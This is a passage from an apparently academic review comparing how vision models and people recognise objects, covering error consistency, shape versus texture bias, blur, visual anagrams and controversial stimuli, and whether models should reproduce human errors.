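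The scores fell into four groups. Xu and colleagues set aside the group in which people were only guessing and concentrated on the two middle groups, of moderate and severe difficulty. They tested 31 models: 13 convolutional networks, nine vision transformers and nine models trained on images with text, most of them versions of CLIP. They ranked the models by averaging κ with misclassification agreement (how often two observers give the same wrong name when both are wrong) and dividing the result by the same average for pairs of people.

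Which models were closest to people depended on how hard the images were. On moderately hard images, the models trained with text and the convolutional networks were closer to people than the vision transformers were, although the transformers were usually more accurate than the convolutional networks on clear images. On severely distorted images, the transformers were as close to people as the models trained with text, and the convolutional networks were less close than either. Under heavy blur or noise, the convolutional networks' κ with people was close to zero. At both levels of difficulty, every model agreed with people far less than people agreed with each other.

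The result for moderately hard images is direct evidence against using accuracy on clear photographs as a guide to how human a model's errors are, since the more accurate family made errors less like people's. A single ranking over all distortions would have hidden this reversal. Its cause is less certain because the models differ in training as well as design. Most of the convolutional networks and transformers learned from ImageNet, while the models trained with text learned from far more data. The transformer group also includes EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network.

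Sorting images by human difficulty does not make models equally accurate on them. If blur reduces a network to guessing, it cannot have a high κ with people who still recognise half of the pictures. The near-zero values for the severe distortions may therefore reflect little more than the convolutional networks failing where people did not. The human figures in the denominator are also uncertain, because each condition had only four people.

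### The silhouette test of August 2026

Athreya and Malladi tested 45 much newer models: 23 closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, seven open chat models that accept images, and 15 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Each model classified the same 80 black silhouettes into 16 categories. The chat models chose from a written list. For each encoder, the researchers used another 80 silhouettes to work out a typical list of numbers for each category, then assigned each test image to the category whose typical list was closest to the image's own.

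The ten people in the comparison were right 71.9% of the time, and 34 of the 45 models did better. The average κ between two people was 0.489, and only four models, all closed, reached it.

| Model | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.372 |
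| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.2% | 0.218 |

These four results contradict any general claim that models cannot make errors as people do. On this test, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the ten people better than a typical pair of them agreed with each other, though it did not exceed the human range. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the average of the other nine, κ ranged from 0.313 to 0.616, so the model resembled the group about as closely as its most typical member did.

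Accuracy still predicted κ poorly. The other 30 models that beat people on accuracy had a median κ of 78% of the ceiling. Across all 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and κ was 0.38, and in 37% of pairs the more accurate model had the lower κ. GPT-5.5 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs, had exactly the same accuracy, but κ was 0.510 for GPT-5.5 and 0.218 for ViT-B/16. Newer versions of a model did not reliably have a higher κ either. κ was 0.431 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.589 for 4.6, 0.329 for 4.7 and 0.389 for 4.8.

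Athreya and Malladi use CLIP and SigLIP to illustrate the split between accuracy and human-likeness. Both models learned from images paired with text, but SigLIP is more accurate and has the lower κ. However, SigLIP is also further above human accuracy, which limits its κ with an average person to about 0.66, compared with 0.92 for CLIP. The plain correlation between the model's successes and the share of people who recognised each silhouette is 0.53 for SigLIP and about 0.62 for CLIP. CLIP still leads, but this modest difference between two models does not show that accuracy and human-likeness are sharply opposed.

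With 80 images, even a modest difference is hard to establish. If SigLIP had recognised one more of the silhouettes that everyone got right and one fewer of those that nobody got right, its accuracy would be the same, but κ would rise by about 0.07, which is most of the gap between it and CLIP. Klein and colleagues found an interval 0.2 wide with 400 images, and with 80 it would be about 0.45 wide. A panel of ten gives steadier values than a single observer, but neighbouring models in the table are still too close to separate.

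The small number of images also makes the headline counts less certain. Only 11 of the 34 models that beat people have a 95% interval clearly above 71.9%. The four models at the ceiling had the highest of 45 noisy estimates, and the highest estimates in a large group tend to be partly due to luck. GPT-5.4 Pro gave no usable answer on six of the 80 silhouettes, so its κ of 0.493 was calculated from the other 74. Testing whether the same four models lead again would require a larger set of images, preferably new ones.

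Models that resembled people on silhouettes did not do so on other tasks. Athreya and Malladi also showed the models three objects and asked which was the odd one out. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the usual human choice 40.4% of the time, while always choosing the object in the same position would have scored 39%. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, at 56.2%. This task tests judgements of similarity rather than errors of recognition, but the results are a reason not to call a model human-like based on one test.

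### Blur and the short glance

Models may also make different errors from people because they receive different visual input. In most of these experiments, people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that cut short further processing, while the model received every pixel. Wolff and colleagues tested how much of the difference in errors this could explain.

Wolff and colleagues began with Imagen, a program that generates pictures from text. Researchers had turned it into a classifier and obtained a κ of 0.31 with people on the model-vs-human images, the highest at the time. One explanation was that learning to generate images makes a model see more like people do. But Imagen also shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. Wolff and colleagues shrank the images in the same way for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that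 does not generate images.

| Input to the model | κ with people | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| People with one another | 0.43 | 72% |

Shrinking the images raised OpenCLIP's κ above Imagen's, so Imagen's result need not be explained by its ability to generate pictures. Blurring the images raised κ further, closing three fifths of the gap between OpenCLIP and people without any retraining, and the gain appeared across all the types of distortion. Blurring also raised κ in almost all the other models the researchers tried, but κ fell again once the blur became too strong.

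Wolff and colleagues had chosen the amount of blur that gave the highest κ on the test images, which could have inflated the result. In a second experiment, they avoided this problem by using a filter that was not fitted to anyone's errors. They built it for a 200-millisecond glance, using vision scientists' measurements of how much contrast people need to see coarse and fine patterns at different speeds of presentation. The filter gave a κ of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the κ for the best blur.

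Part of the gain may come from accuracy, because blur lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human level. But making the task harder does not produce the gain by itself. Removing coarse detail and keeping fine detail also lowered accuracy, and sharply, yet κ was low, so the kind of information the model loses matters too.

So a fair amount of the mismatch in these experiments reflects viewing conditions, and the κ of an unmodified model understates how similar its errors would be if it received the same visual input as people. This weakens the 2020 claim that near-zero κ shows a different strategy. But even with blurring, OpenCLIP is still 0.06 short of the agreement between people. Brief viewing also can't easily explain the low values on the *LAION-C* images, which people could look at for 2.5 seconds.

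Much of the variation between models must come from how they process the image. All the models in the silhouette test received the same sharp images, yet their κ ranged from 0.172 to 0.589. Fine detail may contribute to this variation by misleading some models more than others, and Wolff and colleagues found that blur helped most in versions of OpenCLIP that divide the image into smaller patches.

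Nobody knows whether the blurred model would still resemble people who had longer to look. The eye passes on more fine detail when it has more time, so the filter that best matches human vision would be different.

### Why κ values from different studies are not comparable

The tests were too different to treat these results as a series in which models rose from 0.07 in 2020 to 0.59 in 2026.

| Test | Images | Viewing time | κ between people | κ between a model and people |
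|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues | 1,280 | 200 ms | 0.331 | 0.068 (ResNet-50) |
| 17 sets of altered images, Wolff and colleagues | just under 12,000 | 200 ms | 0.43 | 0.28 (OpenCLIP), 0.37 with blur |
| New distortions, *LAION-C* | 11,400 | 2.5 s | none available | up to 0.4 or 0.45 |
| Silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi | 80 | 200 ms | 0.489 | 0.589 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

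Agreement between people is the ceiling for κ, and it varies between tests, so the same κ can be near the ceiling on one test and well below it on another. Dividing κ by the ceiling helps but does not correct for accuracy, which also varies between tests.

The same network can perform differently on the same kind of image, depending on how it is tested. In 2020, the sixteen networks averaged 54% on silhouettes using the classes they had learned from ImageNet. In the 2026 test, ResNet-50 scored 73.8% because the researchers had used other silhouettes to set up its categories. That change of method alone would alter its κ with people.

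Brain-Score and model-vs-human give different values of κ although they use the same images and human responses. Wolff and colleagues trace the difference to the grey border that Brain-Score adds around each image. The border leaves fewer pixels for the image, which removes fine detail much as blurring does.

The studies also share many of their human observers. The 2020 silhouette experiment and the 2026 silhouette test have the same ten observers, whose responses are also part of the 2021 benchmark. Xu and colleagues, Klein and colleagues and Wolff and colleagues all drew on that benchmark. The shared finding that most models fall short of people is therefore based largely on the same people's errors, recorded in one laboratory in Tübingen.

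## Correct answers reached from different visual evidence

A person and a model both name the great majority of ordinary photographs correctly, but they may rely on different cues. Comparing their errors reveals little about these images. To find out whether the cues differ, researchers have to alter the images so that relying on different cues leads to different answers.

### Why ordinary photographs cannot separate strategies

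In a typical photograph of an elephant, the outline, the grey wrinkled skin and the dusty background all indicate an elephant. A network that used only one of these cues would usually be right, like the network that identified a fish by the angler's hands. A network may even use a cue that people cannot see. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) point out that people tend to photograph pets with phones and wild animals with professional cameras. A network could learn to tell pets from wild animals by the traces each kind of camera leaves in the image.

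A network can name most ImageNet photographs without any information about an object's overall shape. Networks called BagNets examine an image only in small square patches and add up the evidence from each, so they cannot use the way the patches fit together. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, report a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% for a BagNet with patches 9 pixels wide and 86.4% for one with patches 33 pixels wide, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. ResNet-50 may not work in the same way, but its accuracy alone cannot rule that out.

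### Shape against texture

Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing texture. Networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and worse still on drawings that showed only edges. The networks had learned from photographs, so they may have failed because these images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore used cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs.

The researchers made these images with style transfer, which adjusts an image until its layout matches one picture and its fine patterns match another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, and the textures came from 48 pictures of things such as elephant skin or, for manufactured objects, many bottles side by side. All four networks had named these source pictures correctly. People were asked to click on the category they saw and told that there was no right or wrong answer.

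If $n_s$ is the number of responses that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. AlexNet was the closest to people, although it was the least accurate of the four models on ImageNet.

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81% and still reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Since the same architecture could learn to rely on shape, the preference for texture came largely from the training images.

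These results describe a few networks from the 2010s, and some later models behave very differently. Wolff and colleagues list a shape bias of 0.60 for OpenCLIP and 0.99 for Imagen, compared with 0.96 for people. Imagen follows shape slightly more often than people do, so raising its shape bias further would make it less like them in this respect. Blurring the images raises OpenCLIP's shape bias, which keeps rising with stronger blur even after the model's error consistency with people has started to fall.

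### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The shape-bias formula discards every response that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that recognises the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias, 0.8, as a model that recognises them in 80% and 20%. A model's score can also rise just because it has become worse at recognising textures.

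Measured shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. Kim and colleagues tested many convolutional networks on the cue-conflict images. When the networks could give any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, their answers matched the shape on 4% of images and the texture on 21%, on average. With a restricted list of classes, the averages were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 0.16 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, although the networks and images are the same.

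People's score is also hard to interpret, since they may have answered by shape partly because they could not tell what the texture was. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape in some images and the texture in others. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 at chance, 1 when everyone agrees), was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures. Networks that could identify those textures had evidence that people lacked, which is a real difference but not the same as preferring one of two equally visible cues.

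*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three further objections to the design. The "texture" also contains colour and pieces of contour, so a network that follows it may be using local shape. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture covers more of the picture than shape does. People answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

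### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy an observer lost. They disrupted shape but kept texture by cutting pictures into a 3-by-3 or 6-by-6 grid and shuffling the tiles. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine patterns and mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of written names, or pressed "not clear" if they could not recognise the image.

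The table shows the share of accuracy on unaltered pictures that each observer kept.

| Observer | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
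| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues divided images into 36 tiles and shuffled them. They conclude that networks like this one depend mainly on local shape, meaning contours and parts smaller than the whole object. A network that classified by texture alone should cope well with the shuffling, because each tile keeps its texture.

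The result is good evidence against the simplest texture account, but the networks still differ from people. Smoothing reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20% and people's by about 2%. The filter leaves roughly half of the fine texture in place by the researchers' own measures, so the full dependence on texture could be larger. Shuffling could instead overstate the dependence on shape, because it adds false edges where tiles meet, and these may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to the missing shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

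The results of the two experiments can both be right because the experiments measure different things. The cue-conflict experiment measures which cue determines the answer when two cues indicate different objects. The suppression experiment measures how much accuracy depends on a cue when no other cue conflicts with it. ResNet-50 might need small contours to recognise an ordinary cat and still classify a picture as an elephant when elephant skin covers the whole picture.

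CLIP lost about as much accuracy as people did under all four changes, whereas ResNet-50 with basic training differed greatly from people on most of them. On the unaltered pictures, that ResNet-50 was right 95.4% of the time and CLIP 93.6%. The researchers had picked mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, which probably raised its score. The two networks' similar accuracy did not indicate how differently they would respond to shuffled tiles.

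### The same pieces in a different order

The clearest test of which visual evidence a network uses, as distinct from how accurate it is, keeps texture constant. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair built from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it names both pictures correctly. A network that only adds up evidence from separate pieces will give both pictures the same answer, so it cannot score. With nine categories, random guessing succeeds on one pair in 81.

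Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models, including these three vision transformers.

| Model | How it learned | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Both pictures in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | labelled images | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images paired with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

The first two differ by little more than one percentage point in ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs as the other. The best models in the study scored almost as well as people. Networks trained on stylised pictures or against adversarial attacks had a higher shape bias than ordinary networks but did little or no better on the anagrams. Shape bias is therefore a poor measure of whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts.

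DINOv2's success on the anagrams depends on relations between distant parts of the picture. Its score fell sharply when Doshi and colleagues let each image patch in the model's middle layers draw only on its close neighbours, but barely changed when they let each patch draw only on more distant ones. Familiarity with the style could still help explain the gap between SigLIP and ViT-B/16, because the anagrams look like paintings. SigLIP's training data, images and text from the web, probably included many paintings, while the style may be unfamiliar to ViT-B/16.

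### Maps of the regions that matter

Researchers can also ask which parts of an unaltered photograph an observer uses. In ClickMe, an online game, people teach a network to recognise an object by marking the regions they consider most informative. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that different players marked much the same regions, and that these regions were more useful to people classifying the objects than regions that merely stood out.

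For a network, the researchers calculated an attribution map, which marks the pixels that most influence its answer. If $s(x)$ is the network's score for the chosen class on image $x$, the basic map gives each pixel $j$ the value

$$a_j = \left|\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x_j}\right|,$$

the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Linsley and colleagues used a smoothed version and correlated each network's map with the human map for the same image.

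The match between networks and people rose with ImageNet accuracy up to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half of the variance in the human maps. The match then fell steeply among more accurate networks, some of which had begun to respond to backgrounds and even watermarks.

Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in how well networks' internal activity predicts the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain region important for recognising objects. In the public Brain-Score data, predictions improved as networks approached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then worsened as accuracy rose further. The best networks at the 70% level explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. In a second set of recordings, EVA-02, released in 2023 and more accurate than people on the relabelled ImageNet test, predicted the neurons' responses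 no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

The trend lines follow the best match found at each level of accuracy, so they do not show that every accurate network is a poor match. The neural result also does not show which cues a network uses. Two networks could both rely on the elephant's trunk, yet one could represent it in a way that fits the neurons better. The decline is still evidence against the idea that better ImageNet scores will automatically produce better models of vision. Linsley and colleagues' explanation, that networks have learned strategies unlike those of primates, is plausible but needs more direct evidence.

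Attribution maps give only partial evidence of which parts of a picture a network uses. ClickMe players mark the parts of an image that seem informative, whereas a gradient measures how a tiny change to a pixel affects the network's score. A blank area on a gradient map doesn't prove that the network ignores that part of the picture. Suppose a simple network detects an elephant's head and body, gives each a value of 1 when present, adds the values and caps the total at 1. When both are present the sum is 2, so a tiny change to either leaves the score at 1 and the map is blank, even though removing both would reduce the score to zero.

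Adversarial training also teaches a network to resist small changes to pixels, and a gradient measures sensitivity to those changes. The peak at an adversarially trained network could therefore partly reflect a change in the gradient map rather than in the cues the network ordinarily uses. A stronger test would be to cover the marked regions and check whether the network's answer changes.

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether a picture made of lines contained a closed outline. It was right 99.95% of the time, and people were right 88% of the time on a version of the same task. The network's high accuracy did not show that it had learned what "closed" means, because its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines. People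 did as well with white lines as with black ones.

A BagNet reached nearly 90% on the original task. A map of its evidence showed that it relied on the loose end of a short line, which in those pictures indicated an open outline. Funke and colleagues tested whether ResNet-50 used the same shortcut, using pictures in which short lines elsewhere made the clue useless. BagNet failed on these pictures but ResNet-50 did not, so the shortcut did not explain ResNet-50's correct answers.

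### The smallest recognisable fragment

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the least visual information people need to recognise an object. They cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At some point, a tiny further reduction made recognition drop sharply.

The recognition gap is the size of this drop. If 90% of people recognise a fragment and 20% recognise a slightly smaller one, the gap is 0.7. On the fragments Ullman and colleagues found, the average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer models. They concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition but missing from the models.

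But people's responses had determined where each sequence of fragments stopped, so the models were not tested at the limits of their own recognition. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a BagNet, cropping each photograph until the network failed. The network's average gap on the original photographs was 0.99, so it was at least as sensitive to a small loss of information as people were, but at different fragments.

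The value of 0.99 does not mean that the network is more sensitive than people. The human gap is the difference between the shares of a group that recognise each fragment, and the group's members fail at slightly different points. The network's gap is the difference in a single system's confidence, and networks are often nearly certain either way. The search also guarantees some gap, because it selects neighbouring fragments on either side of the 50% line. The part of the 2016 finding that still holds is that people and networks need different fragments, which suggests that they use different features. But Ullman and colleagues' larger claim, that models lack this kind of sensitivity, depended on whether the fragments were chosen by testing people or the network.

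### Images built to make models disagree

If several models all do well on ordinary photographs, a researcher can learn more from images on which they disagree. Golan and colleagues generated such images, which they call controversial stimuli. For two models A and B, they chose two categories, $a$ and $b$, and looked for an image in which A detects only $a$ and B detects only $b$. They gave each image the score

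$$\min\{\,p_A(a),\; 1-p_A(b),\; p_B(b),\; 1-p_B(a)\,\},$$

where $p_A(a)$ is the probability that model A gives to category $a$ being present. Suppose A gives 0.90 to "7" and 0.05 to "3", while B gives 0.80 to "3" and 0.10 to "7". The four terms are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, so the score is 0.80. A computer starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise this score, and the researchers kept images that reached at least 0.75. Whatever people see in the result, they cannot agree with both models.

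The first experiment used nine models that classify handwritten digits, and 30 people judged 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. The second used seven models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In two rounds with 30 people each, participants judged 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. They rated how likely each category was to be present and could rate every category zero. Golan and colleagues then correlated each model's probabilities with each person's ratings.

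Many of the images looked like noise to people, even though one model confidently detected a 3 in them and another a 7. This happened mainly when both models were discriminative, meaning that they had learned only to assign labels. Generative models, which also learn what images in a category look like, predicted human judgements better. The best predictor for digits was a generative model that estimates how well each digit could account for the image. On CIFAR-10, the best was a hybrid trained both to assign labels and to recognise which images are likely. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the other participants' average ratings did.

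The ranking changed on ordinary images. Discriminative models predicted people's responses to normal digits better than generative models did, and a VGG-16 network first trained on ImageNet was best on normal CIFAR-10 photographs. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, the hybrid model was not significantly better than networks trained against adversarial attacks. Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may include a generative element, but the models they compared differed in several ways. Later work found that Imagen's likeness to people came largely from its blurred input, which is a reason for caution about such explanations.

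The test rules out some simple explanations for the models' failures. Both people and models could report that an image contained no digit. One network's training had included pictures without digits, yet it still detected digits in images that meant nothing to people. The main limit is scale, since the experiments covered only digits and tiny photographs in ten categories. Comparing every pair of models on every pair of classes would be impractical for ImageNet, where the 1,000 classes form almost half a million pairs.

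### Slightly altered images, performance and competence

A photograph altered by an adversarial attack usually looks the same to a person, but the network may change its label to an unrelated one. This seems to be strong evidence that the network relies on something people do not use.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks when such failures reflect a deep difference in capacity and when they are superficial. He uses the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics and cognitive science. Competence is the internal knowledge behind an ability, as *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) explains, and performance is the behaviour an observer can record. For example, someone whose eyesight is too poor to read the bottom line of an eye chart still knows the alphabet, and could show it with a larger chart.

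As in the blurring experiment, a network shown altered photographs receives fine detail that people do not. People may therefore be less affected by an alteration because they process it differently, or because they can barely see it. The comparison is fair only if people and the network receive the same detail. For example, researchers can strengthen the alteration until people can see it, or filter it out of the network's input as the eye would.

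Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues reported in 2018 that certain adversarial images could fool both computer vision models and people who had little time to look. Golan and colleagues add that when an attack is allowed to change an image a lot, people sometimes agree with the network about what the new image shows, so the network's answer no longer counts as a mistake. They also saw traces of recognisable digits in controversial images that targeted one of the adversarially trained networks. How similarly people and machines respond to adversarial images is disputed. Funke and colleagues cite work by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers showing that the choice of images and answer options strongly affects whether the two appear to respond alike.

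Firestone's distinction cannot excuse every failure. Saying that a network would have recognised an object under better conditions explains something only if the critic names the condition and matching it removes the difference. Funke and colleagues did both for the recognition gap. They also note that ResNet-50's failure with thicker lines does not strictly prove that it lacks the concept of a closed outline. But if a network succeeds only with the line width and colour it trained on, the simplest explanation is that it learned something narrower than people did.

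### Differences in strategy and differences in test conditions

The recognition gap is the clearest case of a reported difference that came from the test, because it disappeared once the network was tested on image fragments selected for it. The networks' poor results on silhouettes and edge drawings are ambiguous, since they could reflect either a need for texture or a lack of training on drawings. Results on slightly altered photographs are also ambiguous until people and networks receive the same information.

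The cue-conflict results support the view that networks of the 2010s used different visual evidence from people, though the size of the difference is uncertain. The icons and unclear textures probably raised people's shape score, and the texture in the background probably lowered the networks' score. These faults are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 22% and 96%, especially since ResNet-50 also lost far more accuracy than people when texture was weak or tiles were out of order.

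Golan and colleagues' images and the closed-outline task give firmer evidence, because people coped with the same changes that made the networks fail, or could say that they saw nothing. The anagrams avoid the problem of matching test conditions for people and machines, because they can be used to compare two models. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP were tested in the same way, so viewing time, eyesight and response buttons cannot explain why one solved 24% of the pairs and the other 78%. The two models had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, yet at most one of those scores can be close to people's.

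## Which standard a model should meet

Researchers who disagree about whether a model should resemble people often want it for different purposes. Vision scientists tend to want a model that gives the answers people give, including the wrong ones, because they want to explain human vision. Some researchers think a tool, such as one that names photographs, should simply give correct answers. Others expect tools to work better if they organise the visual world as people do, and others think a tool helps people most when its mistakes differ from theirs.

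### Correct answers as the standard for a tool

Most photographs of objects have a correct answer, and people use a tool to get it. A wrong answer is just as harmful when most people would have given it too. Even researchers who want more human-like systems accept this. Ying and colleagues exempt tasks such as proving theorems and predicting protein structures from their recommendations, because copying human errors there could be counterproductive. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, train networks to match human judgements but warn that these judgements are full of flaws and contradictions, so a perfect match may be undesirable in a technical system. Linsley and colleagues think the unfamiliar strategies of very accurate networks could be valuable for analysing biomedical images.

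The main difficulty is that a network can score well on a benchmark by learning how its images tend to be labelled, even when the labels are wrong, as EVA-02 did on ImageNet. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) found in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* that the most accurate networks relied on less human-like evidence than some less accurate ones. They thought shortcuts in ImageNet were as likely an explanation as superhuman recognition.

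Better labels and more varied test images would deal with this difficulty without requiring a tool to make the same errors as people. A developer can still treat a difference from human recognition as a warning sign. If a network recognises wild animals by the traces professional cameras leave in photographs, which no person would do, the developer should test it on photographs taken with phones.

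### Human answers as the standard for a model of vision

A model of human vision should predict and explain what people see, including their errors. If most people take a blurred cat for a dog, a model that labels it "cat" has identified the animal correctly but failed to predict what people see.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, distinguished networks used as statistical tools from networks proposed as computational models of vision. They judged the networks of the time to be valuable tools but only promising, not yet adequate, models of how people recognise objects at a glance.

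Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) are more critical in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. They argue that a network can predict human errors on a set of photographs while using features that people do not use. They want researchers to compare models with the findings of psychological experiments that test a hypothesis by changing one thing at a time. They say that networks at the time explained almost none of these findings.

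Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) replied that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about vision, not a single hypothesis, so the failure of some networks does not refute the whole approach. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) replied that a scientific understanding of vision requires both models that work on actual images and a common scheme for evaluating them.

Both replies are compatible with the demand for controlled experiments, since a common scheme could include them. If, as the first reply holds, networks are a language that can express almost any hypothesis, then the success of one network on one dataset is weak evidence that people see in the same way. Researchers would still have to find out which property of the network produced the success, and that requires the kind of experiment Bowers and colleagues ask for.

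Linsley and colleagues want vision science to develop its own networks instead of relying on those built for AI benchmarks. Among networks past the point where higher accuracy went with a worse fit to monkey neurons, they found no design choice that explained which ones fitted better, whether size, depth, architecture or the variety of the training data. Choosing more carefully among existing networks may therefore not help much. *Human alignment of neural network representations* reports that size and architecture also made essentially no difference to how well networks matched human judgements of similarity, but that the training data and the training task did.

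Linsley and colleagues think deep learning can help explain biological vision. They cite networks that were trained directly on recordings from the salamander retina and have helped show how its cells anticipate motion. Human object recognition is far more complicated, and there is no comparable set of recordings for it.

A scientific model must do more than match human answers, however. A table of every answer that people gave in an experiment would match them perfectly without explaining any of them.

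### How far accuracy and human-likeness conflict

A model cannot be both correct and human-like on an image that people get wrong. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest error consistency (κ) any model could reach with people on the model-vs-human benchmark is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible κ falls towards zero.

To find this limit, they treated a model as a list of right and wrong answers and looked for the list that agrees best with the recorded human answers. Take one type and strength of distortion. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy, $q_j$ the accuracy of person $j$, and $r_j$ the share of images that both get right. The formula for κ then becomes

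$$\kappa_j = \frac{2(r_j - p\,q_j)}{p + q_j - 2p\,q_j}.$$

If the number of images that the model gets right is fixed, only $r_j$ can change. Each image $i$ then has a weight,

$$w_i = \sum_j \frac{T_{ji} - q_j}{p + q_j - 2p\,q_j},$$

where $T_{ji}$ is 1 if person $j$ got the image right and 0 otherwise. The best list is right on the images with the largest weights, which are mostly those that many people recognised. Wolff and colleagues repeated this for every possible number of correct answers and combined the results across 46 conditions.

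The limit of 0.674 is well above the 0.43 that people reach with one another. A model can agree with people more than they agree with one another if it has no random slips of its own. Suppose half of the images are easy and half are hard, and each person recognises 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, with the exceptions falling at random. Any two people then have a κ of 0.36, while a model that is right on all the easy images and wrong on all the hard ones has a κ of 0.60 with each person.

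In this example the model's κ is the square root of the κ between people. The square root of 0.43 is 0.66, close to the calculated limit. The benchmark averages over many conditions, so the resemblance may be partly coincidence, but random variation in people's answers could account for most of the difference.

The fall towards zero at high accuracy is a result of arithmetic. If a person is right 72% of the time, a model's κ with that person can be at most 0.78 when the model's accuracy is 80%, 0.44 at 90% and 0.05 at 99%. The same limits apply to any task with right and wrong answers, including tasks that do not involve vision.

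At such high accuracy, κ also barely depends on which images a model gets wrong. Suppose the person misses 280 of 1,000 images and the model misses ten. If all ten are among the person's 280, κ is 0.05. If all ten are images the person recognised easily, κ is −0.02. A user would care about this difference, since the second model fails where no one would expect it to. A tool can therefore be almost always right and still resemble people in a weaker sense, by failing only on images that people also miss, but κ is a poor measure of this likeness.

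Wolff and colleagues argue that the trade-off is more than arithmetic, because a machine with superhuman accuracy is bound to use features that people do not, which should make its behaviour less like theirs. Their blurring experiment gives this some support, because blurring made OpenCLIP both less accurate and more human-like. But "bound to" is too strong. A model could use the same outlines and parts as people and be more accurate because it never presses the wrong button. People also become more accurate when they have longer to look, without their vision becoming any less human.

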